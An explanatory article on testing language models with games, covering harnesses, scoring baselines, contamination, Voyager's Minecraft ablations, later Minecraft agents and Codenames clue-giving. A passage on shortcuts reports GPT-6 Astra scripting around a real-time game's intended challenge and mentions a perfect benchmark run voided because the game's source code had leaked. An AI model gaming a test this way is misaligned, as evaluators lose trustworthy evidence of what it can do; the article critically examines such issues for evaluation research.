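# Language models as game players: Voyager, Codenames and other games as evidence of general reasoning

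## What it means to test a language model with a game

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Its makers adjust billions of numerical parameters until the program predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. Further training gets it to follow instructions and, in most current models, to write out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are families of such models, many of which accept images as well as text. Researchers have had these models play Minecraft, chess, poker, Codenames and many other games, partly to see how well they play but mainly to see whether they can reason about situations that their training did not cover.

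### From text to moves

A game requires a series of actions, but a language model answers one request at a time. Researchers therefore put the model in a loop where it receives a description of the situation, replies with an action, and receives a description of the result. A language model used this way is called an agent. The software around it, called the harness, turns the game into text or images, offers the model actions and tools, and stores notes.

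Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the loop between agent and game its usual mathematical form. The game has a hidden state. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, which may reveal only part of that state, then takes an action *a*ₜ and gets a reward *r*ₜ. The history so far is *h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *r*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, *r*₁, …, *o*ₜ), and the agent's policy π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) gives the probability of each action given that history. A language model writes its action in ordinary words, so a program has to convert them into a move.

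Take an invented game in which the player must light the lamp of a lighthouse. At step 14 the harness sends the model this text:

> You are playing a text game. Give your reasoning, then one action from the list on a line of its own.
>
> Goal: light the lamp. Step 14 of 60. Score: 10 of 50.
>
> Last two steps: *go up* (You climb to the lamp room.) *examine lamp* (The tank is empty. A square hole in the side would fit a crank.)
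>
> Now: You are in the lamp room. A brass crank lies on the floor. A hatch leads down. You carry an oil can.
>
> Actions: take crank; fill lamp; go down; wait.

The model has no other information. It has no map or picture of the room, and the prompt leaves out step 5 unless the harness copies it in. Suppose the model writes two sentences about needing both oil and a crank, and ends with "take crank". The harness finds the last line, checks it against the list and passes it to the game program, which gives the player the crank and returns the word "Taken". The harness then adds the action and its result to the record, raises the step count to 15, writes a new prompt with a new list of actions, and calls the model again. If the model had written "light lamp", which is not on the list, the harness would have needed a rule for whether to ask again, use up the step with no action, or end the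 playthrough (one attempt at the game from start to finish).

Harnesses differ in how much of a game's history they give the model. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) has 70 short text games with hidden rules, and its basic harness appends each new state to a growing conversation, so the model normally keeps the whole record. The chess harness in *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) sends no history. At each move, the model can fetch the board, fetch the list of legal moves, or make a move. It forfeits the game after ten exchanges without a move, or after three invalid attempts in a row within one exchange. Models without special training in reasoning forfeited 71.9% of their games this way against an opponent that moved at random, and were checkmated in only 2.8%.

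A game result reflects both the model and its harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that when developers test an agent, "we're evaluating the harness and the model working together".

### Scores and baselines

The simplest score is a win rate. Kolasani and colleagues count a draw as half a win, so 50% means as many wins as losses. Qwen2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, drew 96.7% of its games and lost the rest, for a score of about 48%. Its opponent chose uniformly among the legal moves, and another random player in the model's place would have scored 50% on average. The same 48% against a club player would be respectable. A score therefore needs a baseline, and random play is the lowest useful one.

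Points, whether awarded by the game or by the tester, are even harder to interpret on their own. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) used the chess program Stockfish to measure how much single moves worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move was scored as a loss of 1,000, the maximum. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 463.5 on average, while Leela Chess Zero, a neural network built for chess, lost 25.1. Choosing at random among legal moves gave better scores than GPT-5 everywhere except in well-known opening positions, though part of that difference comes from the scoring, since random legal moves never incur the penalty for illegality.

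In long games most playthroughs end before the goal, so testers often report the share of objectives reached. This share can be much higher than the share of tasks completed. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 video games, where the best model made 41.9% of the possible progress but finished only 21.2% of the tasks. A novice human finished 55.3% and a practised one 77.1%. Each human figure comes from one person, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

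A rating puts players of different strength on one scale. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player rated *R* should score on average

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵢ − *R*)/400))

against an opponent rated *R*ᵢ. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. Kolasani and colleagues let models play a chess engine at several fixed strengths and solved for the *R* at which the expected total equals the actual one. A rating carries its baseline inside it, namely the pool of opponents that defines the scale.

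Comparing a model with humans also requires choosing which humans. *SpireBench* ran 20 language models on the card game Slay the Spire at its hardest setting. According to the summary in *AlphaDefect* (2026), the best of them match the average human player but remain far behind experts. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions from the ARC Prize Foundation, compares the number of actions an agent uses with the median among people who completed the same level. People can solve every game in the set. However, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games, so a score of 50% does not mean that a model is half as good as a person.

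### Games before language models

Researchers have tested AI with games since the field began. In 1950 Claude Shannon wrote about programming a computer to play chess, and in 1959 Arthur Samuel wrote about a checkers program that could learn. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. These programs worked from explicit rules and a compact description of the board. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind trained networks to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero then combined learned evaluations of positions with search and self-play, and its AlphaStar applied large-scale training to the real-time strategy game StarCraft II.

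Each of these systems was trained on or programmed for the game it played. AlphaZero used one learning method for several games but needed separate training for each. Its victories showed that the method worked, but the trained Go player could only play Go. Some researchers had wanted a broader test. General Game Playing, a competition format from 2005, gave each program the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language, and the program had to work out how to play it. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) went further and proposed testing general intelligence on games sampled from all those that a suitable description language can express.

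Unlike specialist game engines, language models were not built for any particular game, and they play worse as a result. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced a public arena for matches between models in August 2025, said that specialist engines "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". Specialists still had an advantage in 2026, when Luo and colleagues described a test on Atari games. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning (learning from reward) ranked first, ahead of vision-language models, in 14 of 16 games, even though the games paused while the models thought. But a mediocre game by a general system may be better evidence of general ability than a superb game by a specialist, if the general system's skill comes from something other than training for that game. Whether it does is uncertain in any given case, because the web contains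 many chess manuals and the companies do not publish their training data.

### From a score to a general ability

The argument that games measure reasoning is that a good score indicates skill at the game, and that this skill indicates an ability that would be useful elsewhere. Google calls games "a robust signal" of models' "general problem-solving intelligence". Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, which added poker and the deception game Werewolf to chess, supports this claim by arguing that mastery of diverse games would show proficiency across distinct cognitive skills.

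Whether skill at a game reflects general ability is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Some evidence supports a modest inference from one to the other. *GENSTRAT* (2026) ranked models on 50 computer-generated betting games and used the results to predict their strength on ten new ones before any match took place. The predicted and observed orders had a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. On ten card games without betting, the correlation was 0.83. The ranking therefore largely held when the rules changed, at least among card games from related generators. However, a ranking doesn't show how good the best player is, and card games are very different from work in a laboratory or a law office.

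The move from score to skill looks safer and often is not. A high score can come from at least five other sources.

Recall of training data is the most familiar explanation for good play other than reasoning. A model that plays the first ten moves of a standard chess opening correctly may be calculating, or it may be reproducing moves from thousands of recorded games. Researchers call the presence of such material in the training data "contamination". *Cards Against Contamination*, by AlRashed, Wang and Orabona, introduces a new trading card game because the best strategies for popular games are widely available online. Pleiss and colleagues studied the problem in chess, using 500 positions that occur often in master games, 500 that arose from random legal moves, and 500 with pieces placed at random. At its lowest reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2%,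 8.2% and 51.6% of them respectively. The rules are the same in all three sets, so a player who had mastered them should still follow them in unfamiliar positions. This result applies only to quick answers, though. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 cut its average loss by 72%, but it still played poorly on the boards with randomly placed pieces, and nobody tested human players on those boards for comparison.

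Contamination does not guarantee a high score. *FlashAdventure* (2025), which tested models on old browser adventure games, found that GPT-4o had some knowledge of the games' content that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lacked, but played worse. In one case, GPT-4o failed to carry out an action it could describe.

Some of a model's performance may also come from the harness. Luo and colleagues cite a study of the dungeon game NetHack in which a ready-made library of skills nearly tripled the progress of models that otherwise had to choose every elementary action. The harness may also have helped Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent that issued commands through program code instead of a keyboard and mouse.

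A model's results also depend on the other player. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3 won 90% of its chess games against an opponent that Kolasani and colleagues set to move at random, and drew the rest. Against a real chess engine, it earned a rating of about 758, only slightly above the average on a popular chess website. The choice of partner can also affect results in cooperative games such as Codenames, where one player gives one-word clues and the other guesses. Two copies of one model may understand each other for reasons that would not help either play with an unfamiliar partner.

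Luck can affect the results considerably, because long games cost money and testers run few of them. An agent that wins one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one win in ten attempts, and a demonstration may show only that win. Kolasani and colleagues had each model play 30 games against the random mover, which gives a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way for a true win rate of 50%. *DiG-bench* ran most pairings of model and game only once, so its result for any one game is shaky, though the total over 70 games is steadier. Anthropic points out that the chance of succeeding every time falls with more attempts, so an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

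An agent can also find a shortcut around the intended challenge. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) contains 100 small games that keep moving while the player thinks, including one where the player must click the keys of a rotating keyboard. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games. When it could run code, it wrote scripts that located the keys by image matching and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, and its pass rate rose to 31%. Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the result is supposed to show. The scripts are good evidence that the model can program, but poor evidence that the model itself can perceive and react in time. Other shortcuts can't be defended this way. Luo and colleagues mention a perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 that its author declared invalid because the game's source code had leaked.

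### When the score is low

A low score is just as easy to misread, because the model may fail to make out the situation it is meant to reason about. ARC-AGI-3 presents its puzzles as coloured grids, and Battleday and colleagues suspected that part of the difficulty lay in seeing them. They translated five of the games into short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people needed. Five games is a small sample, and the translation may have removed more than the visual difficulty, but the result makes it hard to attribute low scores on the original grids to poor reasoning alone.

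Alternatively, the harness may not suit the model. OpenAI found that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model had to work the game out afresh at each step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which condenses a long record into a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, but the organisers of the test soon saw a large effect too. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra reaches at best 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that keeps its reasoning and uses compaction. Many reports then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard harness on the same set of unpublished games. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from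 a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage had done so. With the standard harness for both models, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large advance.

ARC Prize has kept the standard harness for a fair reason. It argues that a sufficiently general system should be able to decide for itself which notes to keep, so a harness that manages memory supplies part of the ability under test. OpenAI replies, in effect, that nobody uses the model with those restrictions. The two sides agree on the scores but disagree about which parts of the system count as the player. Newer models may make the dispute less pressing. In the results that Luo and colleagues collect, Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort scores 79.3% with the standard harness and 97.7% with the more generous one.

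Time limits can mislead in a similar way. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of Aggarwal and Welleck's games when they kept moving while it thought, and 75% when the researchers froze each game until the model had acted, so most of its failures came from slowness.

The surest way to find the cause of a low score is to change one condition and play again. Battleday and colleagues did this with 70 games by changing whether the model was told the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 games when it had to discover the rules and 69 when the prompt stated them but gave no hints on strategy. It could evidently read the positions, use the harness and plan a winning line, but mostly lacked the ability to find out how each game worked. Some of the improvement may also have come from having a shorter record to keep track of, since the model hardly experimented when it had the rules. The researchers had noticed that its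 play seemed to get worse as the record grew.

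## Voyager in Minecraft: what the agent did and which parts mattered

Minecraft is a computer game set in a world of cubic blocks, generated anew for each game. It has no story and no compulsory goal. Players dig, craft, build and fight monsters, and most begin by working towards better tools. In May 2023 researchers from NVIDIA, Caltech and three other American universities published Voyager, an agent that plays the game by having GPT-4 write computer programs. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) called it the first "embodied lifelong learning agent" to run on a language model. They also tested the agent with its parts removed or replaced one at a time, which provides some evidence about why it succeeded.

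### From wood to diamond

Minecraft's tools form a sequence because a player needs a tool of one material to collect the next. The player first collects logs from a tree by hand, turns them into planks and sticks, and makes a crafting table. At the table, the player makes a wooden pickaxe from three planks and two sticks, then uses it to mine cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, the furnace smelts the ore into ingots, and a pickaxe made from the ingots can mine diamonds, which the player can then craft into diamond tools. Wang and colleagues wrote out the route to a diamond as ten short tasks, from "Mine 3 wood log" to "Mine 1 diamond".

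These steps are easy to understand but difficult to complete because they depend on one another. An agent that forgets the furnace, for example, gets no further than raw iron. The agent also has to search underground for iron and diamonds.

### One skill through the loop

Each cycle starts with GPT-4 proposing a task. Wang and colleagues call this component the automatic curriculum. The prompt lists what the character carries, the kinds of block and creature within 32 blocks, the terrain, the time of day, the character's health, hunger and coordinates, and the tasks it has completed or failed. The harness omits some of this information at first and includes all of it after 15 completed tasks. GPT-4 is instructed to propose something new but not yet too hard, with the ultimate aim of discovering "as many diverse things as possible". GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, supplies background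 by generating questions about Minecraft and answering them.

In another call, GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript program for the task, which controls the character through Mineflayer, an existing library for Minecraft bots. The researchers added functions for common jobs such as mining, crafting, smelting and fighting. For example, `mineBlock(bot, "stone", 3)` makes the character go to three nearby blocks of stone and collect them.

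Wang and colleagues illustrate the next step with a program that failed. GPT-4 had written a function called `craftAcaciaAxe` to make an axe from three acacia planks and two sticks. Minecraft has no acacia axe, and an axe made from any kind of wood is a wooden axe. The guess was still sensible, since the game has acacia planks and acacia boats. The crafting function could not find the name in the list of items and stopped with an error message that gave the missing name and the line of code. The harness put the message and the faulty code into the next prompt. GPT-4 replied with `craftWoodenAxe`, which makes a wooden axe from the same planks and sticks.

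The researchers had Voyager's crafting function print any shortage of materials, as in "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks". These messages mean the agent can learn a recipe it didn't know by trying to craft the item and failing.

Once the new program has run, a separate call to GPT-4 judges whether it achieved the task. This judge gets a description of the character's state but no picture, so it checks for a wooden axe by looking in the inventory. If the axe is missing, the judge writes advice for the next attempt. After four rounds of code without success, Voyager records the task as failed and moves on, though it may propose the task again later. When a task succeeds, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and an embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers that resembles the lists for texts of similar meaning. Voyager stores the program in its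 skill library under those numbers. For a later task, such as making a wooden hoe, it looks up the five programs with the closest descriptions and pastes them into GPT-4's prompt, where `craftWoodenAxe` might serve as a pattern or a building block. In 309 test retrievals, the relevant program was among the five 96.5% of the time.

### What Voyager achieved

Wang and colleagues ran each method three times, for at most 160 prompting iterations per run. In each iteration, the model writes or revises a program and the harness runs it. No other language-model agent worked in Minecraft without changes, so the researchers adapted three that others had built for text tasks. ReAct has the model write out its reasoning before it acts, Reflexion adds written reflections on what went wrong, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones. The researchers told all three to explore the world and collect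 as many items as possible.

Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 kinds of item in its three runs, or about 63 on average. AutoGPT, the best of the other agents, collected 11, 22 and 25. Wang and colleagues report that Voyager found 3.3 times as many kinds as AutoGPT, but their item lists give a ratio of 3.2, and the abstract of the journal version (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.1. Even Voyager's worst run found more than twice as many kinds as AutoGPT's best. Reflexion found only five kinds in every run, little more than dirt, sand and wood. This is surprising because the researchers had given it the same feedback, error messages and judge as Voyager, and it lacked only the curriculum and the skill library.

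The researchers also counted how many iterations each method needed to make its first tool of each material. The figures below are averages, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Method | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| Reflexion | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
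| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3/3) | 94 ± 72 (3/3) | 135 ± 103 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 ± 2 (3/3) | 9 ± 4 (3/3) | 29 ± 11 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3/3) | 11 ± 2 (3/3) | 21 ± 7 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

The claim that Voyager reached milestones "up to 15.3× faster" comes from wooden tools, which took AutoGPT 92 iterations on average and Voyager 6. The ratio was 8.5 for stone tools and 6.4 for iron. AutoGPT needed only two more iterations to make a stone tool, so the ratios for wood and stone both mostly reflect its slow start. Voyager's count for wooden tools is also so low that one more iteration would have reduced the ratio from 15.3 to 13.1.

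The table also gives AutoGPT a standard deviation of 103 iterations, but three runs that all succeed within 160 iterations and average 135 cannot have one above about 43. It counts iron tools in all three runs, but one of AutoGPT's three lists of items contains no tools. Perhaps the table comes from separate, longer runs, or the ± means something other than a standard deviation.

Voyager's own results held up better than the size of its lead when Yu and Lu (2024) independently repeated the comparison in *ADAM*, using a later version of GPT-4 and their own adaptations of the baselines. Voyager again made wooden, stone and iron tools in every run, after averages of 8, 10 and 27 steps, and it found diamonds in two runs of three. But Reflexion, which had never made a wooden tool in Wang and colleagues' tests, made one in all three runs, after 60 steps on average. AutoGPT made one in two runs,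 after 49 steps on average. Among successful runs, Voyager was therefore about six times as fast as AutoGPT at making wooden tools. The size of the lead depends a good deal on who adapts the competing agents.

Three runs are enough to show that Voyager was much better than these baselines at collecting items, because the gap was large compared with the variation between runs. They show very little about how reliably it can make diamond tools, since one success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. An agent with a one-in-three chance of making a diamond tool would fail three times in a row 30% of the time, so the version without a skill library could easily have failed through bad luck.

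### Which parts mattered

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much the result depends on it. Wang and colleagues removed or replaced six parts of Voyager and counted the different items each version discovered. They give percentages or ratios for three of the changes. The rough item counts below follow from those figures if the complete agent finds 63 items. For the other changes, they show only curves, all of which lie below the complete agent's.

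| Part | Change | Items discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic curriculum | Next task drawn at random from 101 items | 93% fewer (about 4) |
| Automatic curriculum | Fixed list of ten tasks leading to a diamond | Fewer |
| Skill library | No stored programs | Fewer, with little progress late in the run |
| Game feedback | No messages about progress or missing ingredients | Fewer |
| Program errors | No error messages | Fewer |
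| Self-verification | No judge, and four rounds of code for every task | 73% fewer (about 17) |
| GPT-4 as programmer | GPT-3.5 writes the code | Smaller by a factor of 5.7 (about 11) |

The curriculum has the largest effect, but the alternatives it was tested against were weak. A random curriculum may assign a diamond sword before the character has any wood. The fixed list was a route to one diamond, so an agent that completed it would end up with about a dozen kinds of item, plus whatever it picked up on the way. The researchers did not try a simple list of many items in order of difficulty. The experiment therefore shows that the order of tasks matters a great deal, but it is less clear how much GPT-4's judgement in choosing them adds.

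Removing the judge hurt performance partly because the agent could no longer tell when it had finished a task, so it spent four rounds on every one. That allowed at most 40 tasks in 160 iterations, whereas the complete agent could finish an easy task in one round and move on. The judge was useful even though it made mistakes, such as failing to accept spider string as proof that the character had killed a spider.

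When GPT-3.5 wrote the code, GPT-4 still chose the tasks and judged the results, so the large drop in performance came from worse programming. Because Voyager plays well largely by writing correct JavaScript, its results are in part a test of coding.

The skill library, the basis for the claim of lifelong learning, made little difference to how soon Voyager made its early tools. Without it, Voyager made stone tools slightly sooner and iron tools eight iterations later. The library helped late in the runs, when the agent could build on the skills it had stored.

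These percentages are not shares of the credit for Voyager's success. The losses from a random curriculum, a missing judge and a weaker programmer add up to far more than 100%, because each part is of little use when another fails. The researchers also did not remove everything that might matter, since every version kept the ready-made functions for moving and mining, the description of the world in text, and a language model that had learned about Minecraft from the web.

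### Four tasks in a new world

To test whether the skill library was useful elsewhere, the researchers placed the character in a new world with an empty inventory and asked for a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava or a compass. They ran each task three times, with a limit of 50 iterations. For both Voyager and AutoGPT, GPT-4 first split the task into smaller goals.

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, while ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT failed in all of theirs. AutoGPT succeeded in four of 12 when it could use Voyager's library, which Wang and colleagues reasonably take as evidence that other agents can benefit from the stored programs. But Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 without the library, so the library mainly saved it time. It cut the average number of iterations from 36 to 19 for the diamond pickaxe, 30 to 18 for the sword, 27 to 21 for the lava and 26 to 18 for the compass.

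AutoGPT probably failed more because it didn't check whether it had achieved its goals. It counted a goal as complete whenever the code ran without an error, so a program that searched for iron and found none could pass.

Without the library, Voyager made no diamond tool in three runs of 160 iterations when it chose its own tasks. When it was given the goal of making a diamond pickaxe, still without the library, it succeeded in two of three attempts, within 50 iterations. A definite goal therefore seems to have mattered more than the library. The four tasks were new to the library but not to GPT-4, since any Minecraft wiki explains how to make a compass.

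### How far the agent was "lifelong" and "embodied"

GPT-4 itself did not change. The researchers prompted it over the internet and had no access to its parameters. Only the collection of programs and the record of past tasks grew, which is why Wang and colleagues call the result "in-context lifelong learning". Saving a new program leaves the old ones intact, whereas a neural network that trains on one task after another tends to lose its earlier skills. An agent that plays better because of its own notes has learned something in the ordinary sense of the word. But the value of this learning depends on how much the notes help, and the 11 successes without them suggest that they help only modestly. Four tasks in a new world are also a limited test of learning across playthroughs.

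The word "embodied" needs more qualification. Voyager could not see the game. It received the names of nearby blocks, the type of terrain and its exact coordinates as text, and Yu and Lu point out that a human player cannot directly observe much of this. Mineflayer computed how to walk to a given place. If the character died, the harness revived it nearby with all its belongings. The prompt excluded tasks that involved building or placing things, because the judge could not check them without seeing the screen. Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, a gateway to another region of the game, only when people watched the screen and either criticised the result or broke the job into small steps.

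Wang and colleagues were open about the help Voyager received. They wrote that they wanted to push the limits of GPT-4 as a learning agent, "rather than solving the 3D perception or sensorimotor control problems". They therefore declined to compare Voyager with agents that play from the pixels on the screen, and they noted that the GPT-4 service available to them accepted only text. This narrows their claim, because Voyager was embodied in the sense that its programs had consequences in a simulated world, which it then had to deal with.

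Yu and Lu tested how much the text description mattered by removing it. With the description, Voyager found a river in two of three attempts and collected a log near a river in one of three. Without it, Voyager failed every time, which is unsurprising because the agent then had neither a description nor a picture of its surroundings. The test shows that Voyager needed information about the world, but not how well it would have played from images. *VoyagerVision* (2025) later examined the role of visual input in an agent of this design.

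The language model's existing knowledge of Minecraft is harder to remove. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) had already measured some of this knowledge by asking Codex, an OpenAI code-writing model that preceded GPT-4, for the recipes of 391 items. Codex named the right ingredients for 66% of all the items and for 81% of the 37 items in the main sequence of tools. In their work on Voyager, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 understood the game well enough to make a Minecraft wiki optional.

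Besides the acacia axe, GPT-4 proposed a copper sword, which the game did not then have, and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. Simply reciting a recipe book would not produce a copper sword, so GPT-4 seems to have extended patterns it had seen, such as swords of iron and gold. That is a kind of generalisation even when the answer is wrong, but it still relied on Minecraft following the patterns of GPT-4's training data.

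### Minecraft with altered recipes

Yu and Lu undermined that reliance by changing the recipes, so that some items no longer needed their usual ingredients and others needed new ones. With the changed recipes, Voyager made wooden tools in only two of three runs, after 95 steps on average, compared with 8 in the normal game. It made stone tools in two runs, after 152 steps. It never made an iron tool within the 200-step limit, though it had done so in every run of the normal game.

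Their own agent, ADAM, did much better. It starts without knowing what its actions do, because the harness replaces their names with letters. It performs an unknown action several times and records which items disappear and appear. GPT-4 then guesses which items the action requires, and the agent checks the guess by removing them one at a time. Suppose the model guesses that making planks requires a log and a crafting table. The action fails without the log but still produces planks without the table, so the agent drops the table from the requirements. With normal recipes, this testing made ADAM slower than Voyager at everything up to iron tools. With altered recipes, ADAM still made iron tools in all three runs, after 94 steps on average, and found diamonds in two.

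Voyager's early speed did depend on recipes that GPT-4 had already learned, but the comparison with ADAM is too flawed to show that Voyager only recalled recipes while ADAM reasoned. Yu and Lu kept Voyager's messages about missing ingredients, and they acknowledge that these may not have matched the new recipes. Voyager may therefore have had to overcome false feedback as well as outdated recipes, and nobody has measured how it would do with accurate messages. ADAM, meanwhile, could run its experiments in copies of the game that started with any items it selected, and it chose from 41 ready-made actions.

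ADAM's success is better evidence about the language model than Voyager's failure. With altered recipes, GPT-4 and the follow-up checks together identified the right ingredients in all 35 test cases. A small Llama 2 model that Yu and Lu had trained on correct answers about Minecraft recipes got five of 35 right with normal recipes and none with altered ones. So GPT-4 could work out unfamiliar rules from a record of what had happened. But a harness selected the experiments, and designing experiments is a large part of discovering how a world works.

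### Minecraft agents since Voyager

Later researchers kept Voyager's use of code more often than its growing library of skills. MINDcraft, which *MineCEraft* (2026) used for construction tasks, has a language model write JavaScript for Mineflayer, but its developers supply a fixed set of skills. The agents in *PillagerBench* (2025), a test in which teams compete, also use ready-made functions. They use ADAM's method of recording what each action requires and produces, but skip its experiments to save time and rely on observation instead, including messages that report a shortage of wheat for making bread.

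Other agents moved closer to the way people play. JARVIS-1 plans from images and keeps a memory of them, though Yu and Lu note that its designers built the crafting recipes into the system. *Optimus-2* (2025) describes an agent that turns instructions and observations into mouse and keyboard commands. *EviCraft* (2026) is a test that responds to the complaint that text descriptions give an agent too much information. Its harness controls which facts about the world each request can return.

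*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, late 2026) directly tested the kinds of help that Voyager's ablations had left in place. It divided the game into eight stages leading to the Ender Dragon, the final monster, and scored the share of checkpoints that an agent passed. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 30.3% with only screenshots and a simulated keyboard and mouse, 51.2% with tools that described the world in text and carried out single actions such as mining a block, and 98.9% with automated routines for finding paths, gathering materials, crafting and fighting. Using routines of this kind, Claude also killed the dragon in a ten-hour game that it had started empty-handed, which is far beyond anything Voyager did. With only the screen, keyboard and mouse, none of the four models tested completed a stage. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest average in that setting because it kept stopping early, although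 in a 141-hour test covered by Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* it got further than any other AI system.

Xie and colleagues then tested text and ready-made actions separately and together, pausing the game whenever the model was thinking. Claude scored 38.4% with screenshots and keyboard control, 38.6% with text and keyboard control, and 32.6% with screenshots and ready-made actions. With both text and ready-made actions, which Voyager had from the start, Claude scored 81.0%. The researchers ran each stage only once, so the small differences mean little, but the rise to 81.0% is large. An action such as "mine that block" doesn't help much if the model has trouble locating the block in a picture, and knowing the block's position is of limited use if the model can't steer towards it.

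The automated routines also had a narrower benefit than one might infer from the near-perfect score. Xie and colleagues tried the same agents on 20 maps made by Minecraft players, including mazes, puzzles and obstacle courses. Claude averaged only 39.6% on these with the routines, up from 28.4% with the simpler tools, and the other three models gained less than four percentage points. The routines encode how to gather, craft and survive, which helps little in a maze. Voyager's functions for mining, crafting and smelting were similarly suited to progressing to diamond tools, and Wang and colleagues tested Voyager on little else.

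## Codenames and other word games: experiments that change the partner

The Voyager ablations changed parts of the agent, but in a cooperative game researchers can change the agent's partner instead. They have mostly done this with Codenames, a board game from 2015.

Two teams play Codenames, each with a clue-giver and a guesser. Twenty-five words are on the board. Nine belong to the team that starts, eight to the other team and seven to nobody, and the last is the assassin. Only the clue-givers know which words are which. On each turn the clue-giver says a single word and the number of words on the board it refers to, such as "pebble, 2". The guesser then picks words one at a time, at least one and at most one more than the number. Picking a word that is not the team's own ends the turn, and picking the assassin loses the game at once. The first team to uncover all its words wins.

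Researchers often say that Codenames requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what another player knows, believes or will understand. Whether a good score shows this ability depends on the partner. A matched pair is two copies of the same model, and a mixed pair is two different models or a model and a person.

### One clue on a real board

Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen (2025), in *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames*, reproduce a game in which OpenAI's o3-mini filled both roles on one team. The board had these words:

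| Owner | Words |
|---|---|
| o3-mini's team | attic, beam, carp, cheetah, foot, guppy, kilometer, mule, roof |
| Other team | apricot, australia, couch, france, lemon, nightstand, organ, trumpet |
| Nobody | assault, battery, coal, grenade, robbery, solar, spear |
| Assassin | softball |

A clue should fit several of the clue-giver's own nine words and none of the other 16. o3-mini gave "animal" for carp, guppy, mule and cheetah. "Fish" would fit only carp and guppy, while "animal" covers all four at no extra risk, because nothing else on the board is an animal.

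The guesser, another copy of o3-mini, saw the 25 words without their owners and was asked to choose up to four that went best with "animal". The number helped it work out which words the clue-giver meant, because exactly four words on the board were animals. It picked carp, mule, guppy and cheetah, and all four were right.

The next clue was "home", for attic, beam and roof. This seems reasonable to a player who knows which team owns each word, since all three are parts of a house. But the board also had couch and nightstand, and most people would connect a couch with a home sooner than a beam. The guesser chose attic, roof and couch. Couch belonged to the other team, so the mistake ended the turn and brought the opponents one word closer to winning. Theory of mind in Codenames amounts to considering how the board looks to someone who doesn't know the owners, and the clue-giver could have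 foreseen the mistake by doing so.

o3-mini then used "length" for foot and kilometer and "light" for beam, and won in four turns. The board was an easy one, since the researchers had drawn the words from categories such as fish and furniture and kept each category on one side.

### Why identical partners understand each other

The best Codenames programs before language models used word vectors. Like the lists of numbers that indexed Voyager's skill library, these vectors lie close together when the words appear in similar contexts. A basic guesser of this kind, as *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy* (2024) describes it, picks the words on the board in order of their distance from the clue. The clue-giver searches its vocabulary for a clue that lies close to its own words and far from the rest. If *d*(*c*, *w*) is the distance between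 clue *c* and word *w*, it wants a clue and a set *T* of its own words such that

*d*(*c*, *t*) < *d*(*c*, *b*)

for every word *t* in *T* and every word *b* that is not the team's own. When the guesser measures distance with the same vectors, at least as many words as there are in *T* lie closer to the clue than any wrong word does. If the clue-giver announces the size of *T* as its number, the guesser cannot make a mistake.

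The clue may not make sense to another player. A program using Word2Vec word vectors offered "deer" as a clue for buck, bear and robin. Buck is an obvious match, but robin was included only because its vector was closer to the one for "deer" than the wrong words' vectors were. A guesser using different vectors may rank a wrong word above robin, and a person might stop after buck.

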